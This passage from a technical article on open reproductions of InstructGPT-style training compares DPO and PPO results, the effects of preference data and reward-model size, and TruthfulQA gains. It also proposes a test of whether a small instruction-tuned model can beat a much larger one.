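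That choice can matter more than the algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started from Tulu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2, and changed one part of the training at a time. It scored each model on 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

| Training after SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8 |
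| PPO, HH comparisons | 57.9 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback comparisons | 61.0 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback comparisons | 62.2 |
| PPO, UltraFeedback, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with more mathematics and programming prompts | 62.4 |

UltraFeedback contains responses from many models, each rated by GPT-4 on separate qualities such as helpfulness. Replacing HH with UltraFeedback added 4.3 points under PPO. Switching from DPO to PPO added 1.2 points on UltraFeedback and an average of 0.7 across five datasets. Enlarging the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters added 0.6 points, mostly by improving mathematics performance. The extra prompts did not help overall.

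Ivison and colleagues rank the quality of the preference comparisons first by their effect on performance, then the algorithm, the reward model and finally the prompts. This order partly reflects what they tested, because trying 14 datasets but only two algorithms gave data more chances to make a large difference. They also used only one family of SFT models and measured performance with benchmark averages, which are not the same as human preference.

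On HH, PPO scored 57.9 and DPO 57.8, neither far above the SFT model. A correct PPO program trained on HH may therefore show only a small gain on such tests, which a developer trying to match InstructGPT could mistake for a bug. Using a larger reward model also had little effect, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to use a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size.

These experiments also measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 56.6% for the SFT model to 58.0% after PPO on HH, and to 71.5% after PPO on UltraFeedback. OpenAI described InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 as small but significant. PPO can improve truthfulness in an open reproduction, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the comparison data.

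Some later open models have kept the early parts of the recipe and changed the rest. Ai2's OLMo 2, for example, starts with supervised fine-tuning, then learns from preference pairs with DPO instead of using PPO against a learned preference model. It also uses reinforcement learning for tasks whose answers a program can check.

### The small model that beat a large one

OpenAI found that an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters could beat the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. AlpacaFarm comes closest to testing this result, since its 7-billion-parameter model beat Davinci003 in human comparisons. But Davinci003, unlike the original GPT-3, had already been trained to follow instructions. AlpacaFarm's model was also built on LLaMA, a newer pretrained model, so better pretraining could account for part of the win.

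Havrilla and colleagues had models suitable for a comparison across sizes, but their annotators compared each PPO model only with an SFT model of the same size. Their largest model had 125 times as many parameters as their smallest, close to OpenAI's ratio of about 135. Zheng and colleagues did not vary model size systematically.

A team could run a direct test without OpenAI's models by using Meta's OPT family, which DeepSpeed-Chat supports. OPT includes models with 1.3 billion and 175 billion parameters, the two sizes OpenAI compared. The team could train the smaller model through all three stages and ask people to compare its outputs with those of the larger model as Meta released it. The comparison should also include the small model after supervised fine-tuning alone, because AlpacaFarm's results suggest that this stage might be enough to beat the larger model.
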